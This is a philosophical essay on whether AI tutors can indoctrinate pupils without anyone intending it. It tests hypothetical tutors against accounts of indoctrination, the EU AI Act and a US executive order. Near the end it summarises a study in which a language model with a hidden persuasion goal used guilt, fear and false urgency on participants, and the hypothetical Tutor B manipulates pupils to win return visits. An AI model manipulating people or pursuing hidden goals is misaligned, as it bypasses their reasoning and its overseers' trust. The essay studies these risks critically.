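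Indifference is more promising as one part of a definition. Teaching might be defined as indoctrination when it closes pupils' minds because no person or process selected its methods for their ability to show pupils reasons. By this definition, the history teacher is indoctrinating if the pupils can no longer take another explanation seriously, even though the case does not meet White's definition. Lopez's medieval scholar is not indoctrinating, even if some of his students become zealots. Lopez used him to support accounts based on the teacher's aims, but the example supports this definition equally well, because the scholar both cares about reasons and has no wish to close minds.

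This combined definition covers Tutor A and both versions of Tutor B that close minds. The function condition treats those two versions differently, although their pupils had the same lessons and ended up with the same beliefs. This favours the combined definition for anyone who found Feinberg's two teachers a good objection to Snook.

But the combined definition has a similar problem with Tutor C, because whether C's pupils count as indoctrinated depends on whether raters gave marks for explanations on other topics. It also excuses the sincere believer whom Burtt describes, who is not indifferent to reasons, since she gives her pupils what she takes to be excellent ones. On Klenk's view, a sincere attempt to reveal reasons is innocent even when it fails. That clears her for much the same reason as Snook's definition does, because both depend on how the teacher approached the lesson and not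 on its effect on the class.

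## Accounts of indoctrination that need no intention

Burtt's believer may be sincere, but her pupils still end up closed to evidence. Several philosophers hold that teaching indoctrinates when it closes pupils' minds. On this view, Tutors B and C could indoctrinate even if no person or machine intended to.

### Closed-minded belief

Wareham (2017), in *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation?*, defends a version of the outcome test from a 2009 essay by Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena. In this version, indoctrination is teaching that produces closed-minded beliefs. A belief is closed-minded when "excessive emotional attachment" to its truth leaves someone unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons for a contrary belief. The belief has become part of who they are, so evidence against it feels like a threat.

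Suppose two of Tutor B's pupils come across a good article in favour of nuclear power. One feels that accepting its argument would betray the people last term's lessons presented as heroes, and looks for a reason to reject it. The other skims the article and forgets it. On Callan and Arena's account, only the first pupil has a closed-minded belief, because they exclude failures of reasoning that come from laziness or credulity.

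It is harder to imagine a pupil being emotionally attached to the belief that drought caused the famine. Tutor C's pupils may dismiss the evidence about grain policy only because a tutor that was right about everything else told them drought was the cause. If so, their beliefs are unshakeable but not closed-minded in Callan and Arena's sense, and Tutor C has not indoctrinated them. This seems too lenient, since evidence has no more effect on these pupils than on the proud ones. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* describes a man who, like these pupils, isn't refusing to think. He would willingly consider other explanations of poverty, but indoctrination has left him oblivious to them.

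Callan and Arena don't limit indoctrination to doctrines. One of their examples is the claim that the bacterial flagellum, the tail a bacterium swims with, is too complex to have evolved. The claim sounds like ordinary biology, but people can hold it closed-mindedly because it protects a belief in intelligent design. Similarly, Tutor A's pupils might refuse to reconsider the date of an obscure treaty because the founding story depends on it.

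Closed-mindedness also comes in degrees. Wareham points out that if indoctrination had to produce beliefs that nothing could shake, nobody could recover from it. Natacha Tormey, who grew up in the Children of God, a Christian cult, and left at 18, describes her upbringing as indoctrination, and it would be perverse to say that her leaving proves her wrong. People can also abandon a belief that evidence could not shake for other reasons, such as a quarrel with the people who share it.

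### Lessons that protect themselves

In *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli adds a condition about what pupils learn. Ranalli thinks that indoctrination is closed-minded belief caused by "epistemically insulating content", which includes the message that taking the alternatives seriously would be morally or intellectually disgraceful. The content may be true, and it need not be an ideology. A school can indoctrinate pupils in liberal democracy as well as in fascism.

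Tutor B meets this condition if its lessons portray everyone who defends nuclear power as a liar paid by the industry, because pupils then learn to distrust the other side before hearing it. Tutor C's lessons attribute the famine to drought without discrediting people who disagree.

Under this condition, Tutor A indoctrinates if it tells doubters that no loyal citizen listens to rival accounts, but not if the ministry removes those accounts so thoroughly that nobody needs the warning. This is awkward, because just as many people may become closed-minded in the second case. Insulating content is probably a common cause of closed-mindedness, but this example suggests that other causes matter too.

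Ranalli also notes that philosophers disagree about which alternatives a person has to take seriously. Some say those that are likely to be true, while others say those that the person has good reason to think likely. On the second view, a pupil who has never heard of the grain policy is not dogmatic, but she becomes dogmatic if a historian shows her the export records and she dismisses them.

### The intention that remains

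Wareham's account, on which indoctrination is a kind of teaching, still requires one intention: the teacher must intend the pupil to learn something. Wareham adds that the pupil's belief must resemble what the teacher meant to teach. This condition rules out a case in which a child hears a lesson on parasites and develops a delusion that parasites have infested her. The lesson may have set off the delusion, but the teacher has not indoctrinated her.

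Taken literally, this condition would mean that Tutor B did not indoctrinate its pupils, because the school meant them to learn about the nuclear debate and nobody meant them to learn that one side was right. But Tutor B's case is unlike the child's delusion, because its lessons contained the belief that its pupils acquired. The condition could be changed slightly to require that the belief resemble what the lessons taught, whoever or whatever wrote them, which would deal with both cases. The only intention then required would be the school's intention that its pupils learn from the tutor, and every operator of an AI tutor has that intention.

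### From one teacher to a system

The philosopher Rebecca Taylor objects in *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) that the leading outcome accounts are too narrow, because they cover only the danger to knowledge and only the relationship between an indoctrinator and the person indoctrinated. Taylor thinks being closed-minded also threatens understanding. Tutor C's pupils may know that the rains failed that year, but they don't understand the famine unless they can see how the weather, grain prices and government policy affected one another.

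On Taylor's system-based account, actors with authority contribute to producing or reinforcing closed-mindedness, and none of them has to do it alone. Reinforcement matters because many pupils are already closed-minded when they arrive at school, and a school that makes them more so has contributed even though it was not the original cause. Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, describes small villages where everyone notices and disapproves of unusual beliefs. A child there learns which opinions are safe, though perhaps no villager has tried to teach this.

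John White's 1967 definition requires the teacher to be trying to fix a belief. Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, reports that White still preferred an intention-based view in his 2017 reply to Taylor and argued that indoctrination is mainly driven by policy. That fits Tutor A, where the policy is in the contract. But if the policy has to aim at closed minds, neither Tutor B nor Tutor C has one. Carreon's own proposal requires neither an intention nor an outcome, only a practice that instils beliefs without question and could lead to closed-mindedness, which almost any hurried lesson could do.

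Martin (2023), in *Educational Institutions and Indoctrination*, takes a middle position. He argues that an institution indoctrinates when it uses its authority to support a norm that some belief should be exempt from challenge just because it is that belief. Drawing on Jürgen Habermas's theory of public debate, he holds that this harms the public as well as individual pupils. His definition does not depend on any one teacher's aims, but the institution must still use its authority in order to support the norm. The ministry behind Tutor A does this, but the schools that use Tutors B and C don't, even if their pupils come to treat the tutor's answers as beyond challenge.

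### The hidden curriculum

Schools teach things that are not on the syllabus. In 1968 the American educationist Philip Jackson called these lessons the hidden curriculum. Children who spend years queuing, raising their hands and waiting for marks learn patience, obedience and whose opinion counts. Teachers may not know they are teaching any of this.

William Hare (2007; not the R. M. Hare who wrote about multiplication tables) describes two ways schools can close minds in *Ideological Indoctrination and Teacher Education*. Teachers may abuse their power by discouraging questions, or a view may escape scrutiny because it has become what Karl Popper called uncritical common sense. Tutor A resembles the first case and Tutor C the second. Hare thinks the danger in both is that pupils lose the ability to assess what they are learning.

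Hidden lessons can also come from habits. Witmer (2023), in *What is to be done?*, describes a teacher who unconsciously looks disgusted whenever a pupil voices certain ideas. The teacher doesn't mean to discourage those ideas, but the reaction is systematic, and over a year the class may learn to avoid them. An AI tutor could do something similar in text, for instance by answering one opinion with "Great point!" and another with a paragraph of caveats.

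A tutor may teach a more general lesson through the form of its answers. If every question about the past gets one confident paragraph within seconds, pupils may conclude that history consists of settled answers. Burtt thinks a teacher indoctrinates if their actions over a long relationship tend to give pupils a habit of holding beliefs without regard to evidence. By that test, a tutor could indoctrinate even if all its answers were factually correct. It could also do much to give pupils the opposite habit by showing them where historians disagree and asking what evidence would settle the matter.

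### Whether an AI tutor has authority

Taylor's account requires actors with authority, and software may not have any. A teacher can have at least two kinds of authority. One is power over pupils, such as the power to set marks. Another is standing, which gives pupils a reason to believe something because the teacher says so. A school can give an AI tutor the first kind by counting its exercises towards the final grade.

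Some evidence suggests that AI tutors have the second kind too. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes how 190 medical students used an AI teaching assistant, and reports that students may put more trust in a system that draws only on selected expert sources than in one that draws on general information. If so, a label such as "based on the approved syllabus" might increase a tutor's authority whether or not the answers improved. But these students were adults in a demanding degree course, and younger pupils might respond quite differently.

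Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* is more doubtful about AI teaching. It argues that pupils cannot have a real social relationship with a language model, because nothing behind the text holds itself to a standard or expects anything of them. The lack of a relationship may explain why an AI tutor's praise motivates some pupils less than a teacher's would. But it doesn't show that pupils will disbelieve the tutor, since people believe railway timetables without having any relationship with them.

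Taylor's account can apply to an AI tutor even if the tutor, like a timetable, is not an actor. The school that tells pupils to learn from the tutor is an actor with authority, and so are the ministry that approves the product and the examiners who reward its answers. They may close pupils' minds partly through the tutor, as they can through a textbook. The account applies less clearly if a pupil hears the drought explanation from a chatbot that a cousin recommended, because the chatbot lacks the support of these authorities.

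On this reading, Tutor B and Tutor C both belong to systems that indoctrinate. This is true of Tutor B whether its pupils return because their minds have closed or because the lessons are easy to read. The accounts disagree more about Tutor C.

| Account | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Indoctrinates | Indoctrinates |
| Callan and Arena | Indoctrinates if pupils become emotionally attached to the belief | Probably doesn't |
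| Ranalli | Indoctrinates if its lessons make the other side seem disgraceful | Doesn't |
| Taylor | Part of a system that indoctrinates | Part of a system that indoctrinates |
| Martin | Doesn't | Doesn't |

### When an AI tutor deserves trust

If a school's endorsement gives a tutor authority, the school ought to know whether the tutor deserves it. *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* (Tanchuk and Taylor, 2025) proposes five criteria for judging whether people, tools and institutions are credible sources of knowledge: epistemic motivation, epistemic inclusivity, epistemic accountability, epistemic accuracy and reciprocal epistemic transparency. The table restates each criterion as a plain question and applies it to the two tutors.

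| Criterion | A question it suggests | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Does anything steer it towards helping pupils to know things? | No, its training rewards return visits | Yes, its training rewards clear and accurate answers |
| Inclusivity | Does it draw on everyone with something to contribute? | It drops the case for nuclear power | It leaves out the historians of grain policy |
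| Accountability | Can someone challenge it and get a correction? | Only if the companies act on complaints | Only if the companies act on complaints |
| Accuracy | Are its claims true? | Perhaps one by one, but the whole misleads | On most topics |
| Reciprocal transparency | Can tutor and pupil each see how the other reached a conclusion? | Pupils cannot see what training rewarded | Pupils cannot see which sources shaped the answer |

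Tutor B fails the first question, and a careful school would not buy it. Tutor C does well on motivation and fairly well on accuracy, so a school could reasonably trust it. But that trust also makes its famine lesson hard to dislodge. Pupils who have checked the tutor's answers on twenty topics and found them correct have good reason to believe its answer on the twenty-first. A school could guard against this by teaching pupils that even a reliable source may be wrong on a particular topic, and by making sure the tutor is never their only source.

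Tanchuk and Taylor argue that the judgment doesn't fall to pupils alone, because responsibility for trust is shared. They say this responsibility includes a duty to work together to improve the environment in which people form beliefs.

### Whether research with language models must indoctrinate

When researchers use a general chatbot, no school gives it authority. In *Illumination or Indoctrination?*, Reimers and Guo (2026) reproduce a conversation they had with Google's Gemini, during which the idea emerged that using language models for research might indoctrinate the researcher. They disagree about whether it must. They begin to work out the conditions under which it would, but they mainly want to alert other researchers to the problem.

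A conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence for a claim about chatbots, since these systems readily develop whatever theme a user brings up. The claim that indoctrination is a necessary consequence is also so strong that, on an outcome test, one researcher who used a language model for years and still changed her mind when the evidence changed would refute it. Someone could defend the claim by redefining indoctrination as dependence on the model's way of dividing up a subject, which a researcher might never notice, but people depend in the same way on their native language and on the library catalogue.

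More plausibly, if most researchers in a field consult the same few models, they may all overlook the same explanation, and each will find that colleagues agree. Taylor's account fits this situation well, provided that the researchers have become closed to the explanation and have not merely missed it.

### The objection that closed minds have many causes

Peterson's objection to outcome tests is that a teacher may have nothing to do with how pupils hold their beliefs. Witmer lists friends, parents, churches and the mass media among the other possible causes, and suspects that many people are inclined to be dogmatic from the start. Closed minds are also difficult to identify, because agreement within a group doesn't show that its members hold their beliefs uncritically, most people avoid arguments that would test their beliefs, and judging how well someone responds to a challenge can take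 detailed knowledge of the subject. Thomas Green thought indoctrinated people might even use reason "as a weapon" while believing they were inquiring.

AI tutors make part of this problem easier, because a company can give different lessons to large groups of similar pupils and compare the results. In the hypothetical trial of Tutor B, the one-sided lessons accounted for about 50 of the 60 closed minds. For any one of those 60 pupils, the chance that the lessons were the cause is therefore about five in six, though nobody can be certain.

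The harder problem is that causes can depend on one another. Suppose that Tutor C's pupils also use a textbook, which may or may not share the tutor's slant, and that closed minds about the famine are distributed as follows.

| | Fair textbook | Slanted textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Fair tutor | 5% | 10% |
| Slanted tutor | 10% | 60% |

If the textbook is fair, the tutor's slant closes the minds of another 5% of pupils. If the textbook is slanted, the tutor's slant closes the minds of another 50%. The textbook's slant has the same effects, depending on whether the tutor is fair or slanted. When both are slanted, removing either slant would lower the figure by 50 percentage points. Attributing 50 points to each would give a total of 100, but together they raised the figure by only 55, so the tutor has no fixed share of the damage.

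This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how much Tutor C indoctrinates by itself. It is much less of a problem for Taylor, whose account concerns the effect of the whole arrangement. A school needs to know how to prevent the harm, and the figures also show that correcting either the tutor or the textbook would prevent most of it.

### The objection about failed attempts

Beddor (2023), in *What Is Indoctrination?*, responds to the objection that an outcome test seems to excuse people who try to indoctrinate others and fail. In the paper's example, someone bombards another person with Marxist propaganda but only drives them further from Marxism. Beddor calls this a failed attempt to indoctrinate, which people can still condemn, just as courts punish attempted murder.

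Wareham allows us to call a way of teaching "indoctrinatory" if it is likely to produce closed minds, whether or not it has yet done so. A school that saw the results of a trial could therefore reject Tutor B as indoctrinatory before any of its own students had become closed-minded.

### The objection that almost all schooling would qualify

Pavel takes this objection furthest in a January 2026 essay on the APA Blog. She asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about the country whose flag hangs in their classroom. Her own first course in political philosophy shaped her interests and later reading in ways she could not have examined at the time. Under definitions that take account of a pupil's family and community, she adds, the same lesson would be indoctrination for one pupil and not for another. She also suspects that people would be less troubled by closed-minded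 devotion to individual liberty than to a religion.

Variation between pupils is not a strong objection to defining indoctrination by its outcome. Peanuts are dangerous to only some children, and a school kitchen can take precautions without testing every child each day. The definition is also not at fault when people apply it more harshly to religions they dislike, because under an outcome test a secular belief and a religious one count the same if pupils hold both in the same way.

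But taken literally, an outcome test does cover multiplication tables and much else that schools teach young children. One response is to accept that some indoctrination is harmless, as with Ranalli's pupils who dismiss flat-earth theories. Another is to rely on Callan and Arena's phrase "due regard". A child who won't listen to arguments that seven times eight isn't fifty-six still gives due regard to every serious argument, because there are none on that side. Someone who won't listen to the argument that grain policy helped cause the famine does not, because that argument is a serious one.

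The second response requires someone to judge which evidence is serious, and Pavel is right that no neutral procedure can do this. Teachers and examiners already make such judgments when they mark essays. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, holds that indoctrination is avoidable and that it is a distinctive vice of teaching. Taylor's account is harder to reconcile with Hand's second point than with the first, because it attributes indoctrination to many people who are not teachers.

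### The objection that the word is too partisan

Pavel also thinks that talk of indoctrination helps people decide what schools should teach without defending their answers. Peterson collected earlier examples. In 2001, opponents of a civics curriculum in Minneapolis called it taxpayer-funded indoctrination because it emphasised environmentalism and multiculturalism. In 1988, a group of parents in Ottawa tried to keep peace studies out of schools because they considered it political. Neither group explained how the lessons would affect the way pupils held their beliefs.

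Accusing someone of indoctrination can do some of the same harm as indoctrination. Witmer points out that someone who believes a group indoctrinates people has a ready excuse to ignore whatever the group says. A parent who hears that Tutor B indoctrinates children about nuclear power might dismiss every argument against nuclear power, including the good ones.

These are reasons to make the accusation more carefully. If someone complains that Tutor B's lessons leave another 50 pupils in 100 unable to weigh evidence, the company can check the claim and try to answer it. The complaint is just as strong without the word "indoctrination", and it would also apply to a tutor whose slant the person complaining liked.

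### Indoctrination without an indoctrinator

Snook thinks we should not blame people for what they did not intend. Even if he is right, teaching could still indoctrinate pupils without anyone intending it, much as Wood thought a market could manipulate people without a manipulator. We could decide separately whether anyone is to blame. On this view, both of Feinberg's teachers indoctrinated their classes, but they might deserve very different treatment.

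The word "pollute" already works this way. A factory pollutes a river if its waste poisons the fish, whether the owner intended this, was careless, or relied on a filter every expert had approved. People who say this are criticizing what has happened to the river and giving a reason to clean it up, but they leave open whether the owner is guilty.

Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, would resist extending "indoctrinate" in this way. Raimondi describes a pattern of reasoning that protects and strengthens itself, and accepts that it can arise spontaneously, as in echo chambers. Raimondi counts it as indoctrination only when a manipulator tries to produce it because it suits them. On this view, Tutor B's pupils might think exactly as Tutor A's do without having been indoctrinated.

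Raimondi's distinction helps us decide whom to be angry with, but "spontaneous" poorly describes what happens to Tutor B's pupils. A school required them to take the lessons, and a company's training procedure selected those lessons over better ones. If we say only that these pupils are closed-minded, we leave out that their education made them so, which is what anyone trying to prevent this would most need to know.

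### Negligence and responsibility gaps

Once blame is separated from the definition of indoctrination, negligence is an obvious basis for blame. Peterson tried to include negligence in the definition of intention, and the result was no longer an intention test. Accounts that need no intention avoid this problem because they use negligence only to decide who was at fault.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is at fault when a machine that learns does harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot bear the blame. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard replied that our practices of holding one another responsible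 are flexible enough to cover these machines.

The gap looks small in Tutor B's case. Its developer could not have predicted that the lessons would turn against nuclear power, but negligence doesn't require such detailed foresight. A restaurant that leaves meat out overnight is negligent even if it can't predict which customer will fall ill. Tutor B's developer rewarded only return visits, so it should have expected the tutor to sacrifice something else for them, probably good teaching. After OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025, partly because of a reward based on users' approval, no developer could reasonably think such rewards were harmless.

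Tutor C comes closer to what Matthias described. Its developer rewarded accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem with the tutor's account of this famine. The developer may have been negligent if it checked none of the tutor's lessons on colonial history, because it should have expected the sources on that subject to be uneven. If it checked a sensible sample and the famine wasn't in it, blaming the developer would be unfair.

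The school may be more at fault than the developer. In *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, Standley (2025) considers it almost uncontroversial that educators have some moral responsibility to help students form well-supported beliefs by reliable and ethical methods. Merry argues that parents owe their children some idea of what other people believe, so that the children can compare. If schools owe pupils at least as much, a school that made Tutor C its only source on colonial history was careless, even though it could not have known about the slant.

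### A duty to repair

Suppose, however, that everyone took reasonable care. The school used other books and the developer checked its samples, but the pupils' minds closed anyway. The pupils still cannot respond to evidence about the famine, even though nobody is to blame.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver he was not to blame, but we would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on like a passer-by. Because he hit the child, he may feel he has to do something for the family. A company whose tutor has closed pupils' minds is in a similar position, and it has also taken money for the lessons. It can owe the pupils a remedy even if it is not to blame.

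The shared responsibility that Tanchuk and Taylor describe may become nobody's unless it is assigned to particular parties. It makes sense to divide it according to what each party can do. The developer can correct the model, the deployer can work out which lessons contained the slant, and the school can reach the pupils.

Reaching the pupils is the hardest part, because a letter saying that the tutor had misled them about the famine might persuade some and offend others. Witmer recommends pointing to the details of an argument so that people can see its faults for themselves, instead of telling them that they are victims of indoctrination. Raimondi thinks that adding good teaching alone can make indoctrinated people more extreme, and suggests influencing their feelings and making them aware of how they form beliefs. A history teacher might follow both suggestions by giving the class the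 export records without mentioning the tutor, letting them estimate how many people the grain could have fed, and then asking what they would have said about the famine a week before.

Pupils who have left school will miss that class, and they may never hear that there was anything to reconsider if nobody recorded which year groups took the lesson. A school can keep such a record without storing anyone's conversations. If it chose not to, it would be partly to blame for failing to correct the slant, even if it was not to blame for the slant itself.

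## How laws, company rules and AI evaluations treat unintended influence

A company may owe pupils a remedy without having broken any rule. Whether it has broken one can depend on whether the rule requires intention. The EU's AI Act, a US executive order on ideological bias and a Google DeepMind study of manipulation all deal with ways AI can mislead or influence people. None of them defines indoctrination or uses Snook's criterion of belief regardless of the evidence, but writing each one required a choice between intention and effect.

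### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" distorting people's behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
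3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added the word "effect" during the negotiations.

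The Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban does not require anyone to intend the distortion. In one example, a company builds a chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban still applies if the company could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

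Under the guidelines, the objective can also be the system's own, since a system may have "implicit objectives" that no one programmed. Tutor B's training objective was not an aim in Snook's sense, but a regulator would not need to decide whether it was, because the effect is enough.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the German regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*). In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the Act, which it says keep the main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The changes added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

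### The word "purposefully"

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" seems to restore the intention requirement that "or the effect" removed. The Commission narrows that requirement partly by treating deceptive techniques as a separate category, so that "purposefully" applies only to manipulative ones, although the grammar would allow it to apply to both.

The Commission also interprets "purposefully" as describing the technique. A technique qualifies if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. It can qualify even if no human wanted the system to use it. The system may have learned the technique from training text full of manipulation, or because manipulating human raters earned it higher scores.

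Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. This condition is odd as a test of purpose, because precautions don't make manipulation any more or less accidental. The exception makes better sense as a negligence rule like Peterson's, and elsewhere the European Commission tells regulators to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Snook's definition gives companies a reason not to check how their systems influence people, and a negligence rule removes much of that reason.

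While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman suggested a different interpretation in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). They used Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, under which Tutor B could manipulate purposefully even though no person intended it to. But a regulator would have to show that the tutor behaves as if it were planning, which is hard for a system that may have learned only a habit.

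A court could also interpret the clause more narrowly than the Commission does. Suppose a games company programs a chatbot to make players feel guilty about logging off, to keep them playing for ten more minutes, and some of them stop sleeping. The company manipulated its players on purpose but did not intend the sleeplessness that resulted. On this interpretation, "purposefully" and "effect" are compatible because the first describes the manipulation and the second its result, and a system that nobody meant to be manipulative falls outside the ban. The Commission itself says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its guidelines are therefore a good guide to how regulators will approach a case like Tutor B's, but a less certain one to how the Court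 would decide it.

### Whether a closed mind is a significant harm

For the three invented tutors, intention may matter less than the conditions about behaviour and harm. The Commission accepts that a system can impair people's decisions by interfering with how they form beliefs. But the belief must still lead to a decision, and a fourteen-year-old who will never reconsider nuclear power may have nothing to decide about it until she can vote. Franklin and colleagues warned that a system can change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later, and they wanted the Act to cover preferences too. The final text refers only to behaviour.

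The harm must also be significant, and the main kinds the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. An unshakeable belief about a famine is not obviously any of these. But the Commission gives more weight to harm that lasts, affects many people or falls on children, and all three apply to the tutors. It also warns that children are impressionable and that exploitative systems can shape their values and beliefs. Its examples, though, are things like self-harm, eating disorders, addiction and fraud, so a regulator who treated a closed mind as psychological harm would be going well beyond them.

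A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), fits pupils better in one respect. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It also doesn't require the system to impair an informed decision, because children are already less able to make one. But it has the same conditions about behaviour and significant harm, and the Commission gives software that supports children's learning as an example of what the ban normally doesn't cover.

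### The US order on ideological bias

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), relies on intention more openly. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, which must follow two principles. Under one of these, ideological neutrality, "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. OpenAI's promise about objectivity in its system messages also covers only intentional acts.

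The rest of the order depends less on intention. Just before the sentence about developers, it requires models to be neutral tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", without mentioning anyone's intentions. The other principle, truth-seeking, requires models to put historical accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model can fail to do this whatever its makers wanted. It can also fail without affecting anyone, because the order concerns what a model writes, not what readers come to believe.

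One of the order's examples shows how hard it can be to say what a developer intentionally encoded. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which the order attributes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The developer may well have intended its pictures of people to be diverse without intending any inaccurate pictures of historical figures. Whether it intentionally encoded the fault depends on whether the test applies to the general policy or to its result in this case.

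The order gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance to agencies. The guidance had to take account of technical limitations and leave companies free to comply in different ways. It also had to let them show openness about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the model's specifications or evaluation results. Contracts signed after the guidance must include both principles. If a company loses its contract for breaking them and not fixing the problem within a reasonable time, it pays to remove the model. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the contracts would commit companies to a standard of truthfulness, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

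Disclosure is much easier to check than intention, but a system prompt shows only the slants that somebody wrote into it. Tutor A's slant would be obvious from its prompt, while the prompts for Tutors B and C would look harmless. An evaluation might reveal the slant in B or C if the company had happened to run one on nuclear power or the famine.

Disclosure also does little for the pupils, since few twelve-year-olds would read a system prompt even if the school displayed it. A ministry that published Tutor A's instructions would still want pupils to accept the founding story without question, so Snook would still call it an indoctrinator.

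### The three tutors under the EU and US texts

Suppose companies sold all three tutors to schools in the EU and to a US federal agency that runs schools on military bases. The table gives the most likely verdicts.

| Tutor | EU: manipulative or deceptive technique? | EU: banned? | US: judgments intentionally encoded? | US: fails truth-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | Yes | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes, but allowed if pupils can readily see them | Yes |
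| Tutor B | Probably | Only if significant harm is likely | No | Yes |
| Tutor C | Probably not | No | No | Yes |

The ministry's aim makes Tutor A the clearest case of a purposeful technique, but in the EU that aim is not enough without significant harm. The US order does not define "developers", so it is unclear whether the word covers the supplier that wrote the instructions or only the company that trained the model. The buyer also asked for the slant. An agency head who bought Tutor A would be disobeying the president, but the order gives parents no right they could enforce in court. Parents in the EU could at least complain to a regulator, although each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

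The two texts differ most over whether Tutor B's developer must have intended the tutor's influence to be at fault. Under the Commission's interpretation, lack of intent is no defence, because training for return visits can teach a system to manipulate people, just as training for raters' approval can. The developer might reply that it was only trying to keep its users, which the Commission accepts as legitimate if the system respects their autonomy and does not seriously harm them. The Commission would also allow even subliminal techniques in a language-learning product if users knew about them and freely agreed, but Tutor B's developer could not easily rely on consent, because pupils usually have no say in which tutor their school picks. Under the US rule on encoded judgments, by contrast, the developer has done nothing wrong, because it did not intentionally encode a judgment about nuclear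 power.

Tutor C fares worse under the US rules than under the EU's. The Commission does not normally count false or misleading statements as deceptive if a system makes them incidentally, especially if the company has warned users and added safeguards. It is less lenient in sensitive settings, and gives education as an example. Even so, a one-sided account of a famine is unlikely to cause the kind of harm the Act requires. The US truth-seeking principle does not require harm. Tutor C fails it by presenting one explanation where reliable sources conflict, unless the agency attributes the failure to technical limitations. It fails even though the US order refers to intention and Tutor C looks the most innocent of the tutors on Snook's test.

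### What Google DeepMind's study measured

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". They see growing public interest in the risk, based partly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. They point out that the EU's definition relies mainly on harmful outcomes, and they want to count attempts as well, because trying to get round someone's reasoning fails to respect that person even if it doesn't work. Snook held the same view of attempts to indoctrinate.

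Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated their opinion again. They then had chances to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. About a third learned from cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of this group, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

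Another language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only the hidden goal.

More cues did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at getting them to switch sides or invest their bonus. In health, it was better at getting them to switch sides, while the version with only the hidden goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. People tended to change their beliefs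 less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other people. These last results are only correlations, and the model may have tried fear or guilt because a participant was resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but they measured wording and effect, and neither shows whether the model acted deliberately. A reply that plays on a reader's fear contains a manipulative cue whether the model was trying to frighten the reader or only imitating its training text. Honest argument can also change beliefs, which is why they call their measure of belief change persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. The only clear intention in the experiment came from the researchers, who gave the model its goal.

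To find out whether the model was using the cues to persuade, they could use Ward and colleagues' test and check whether the cues stopped once the model was told that a participant already agreed with it. To measure unintended influence, they would need a group who talked to the model when it had no hidden goal. A school could not use the 8.8% figure to judge Tutor B, because Tutor B was never instructed to persuade anyone.
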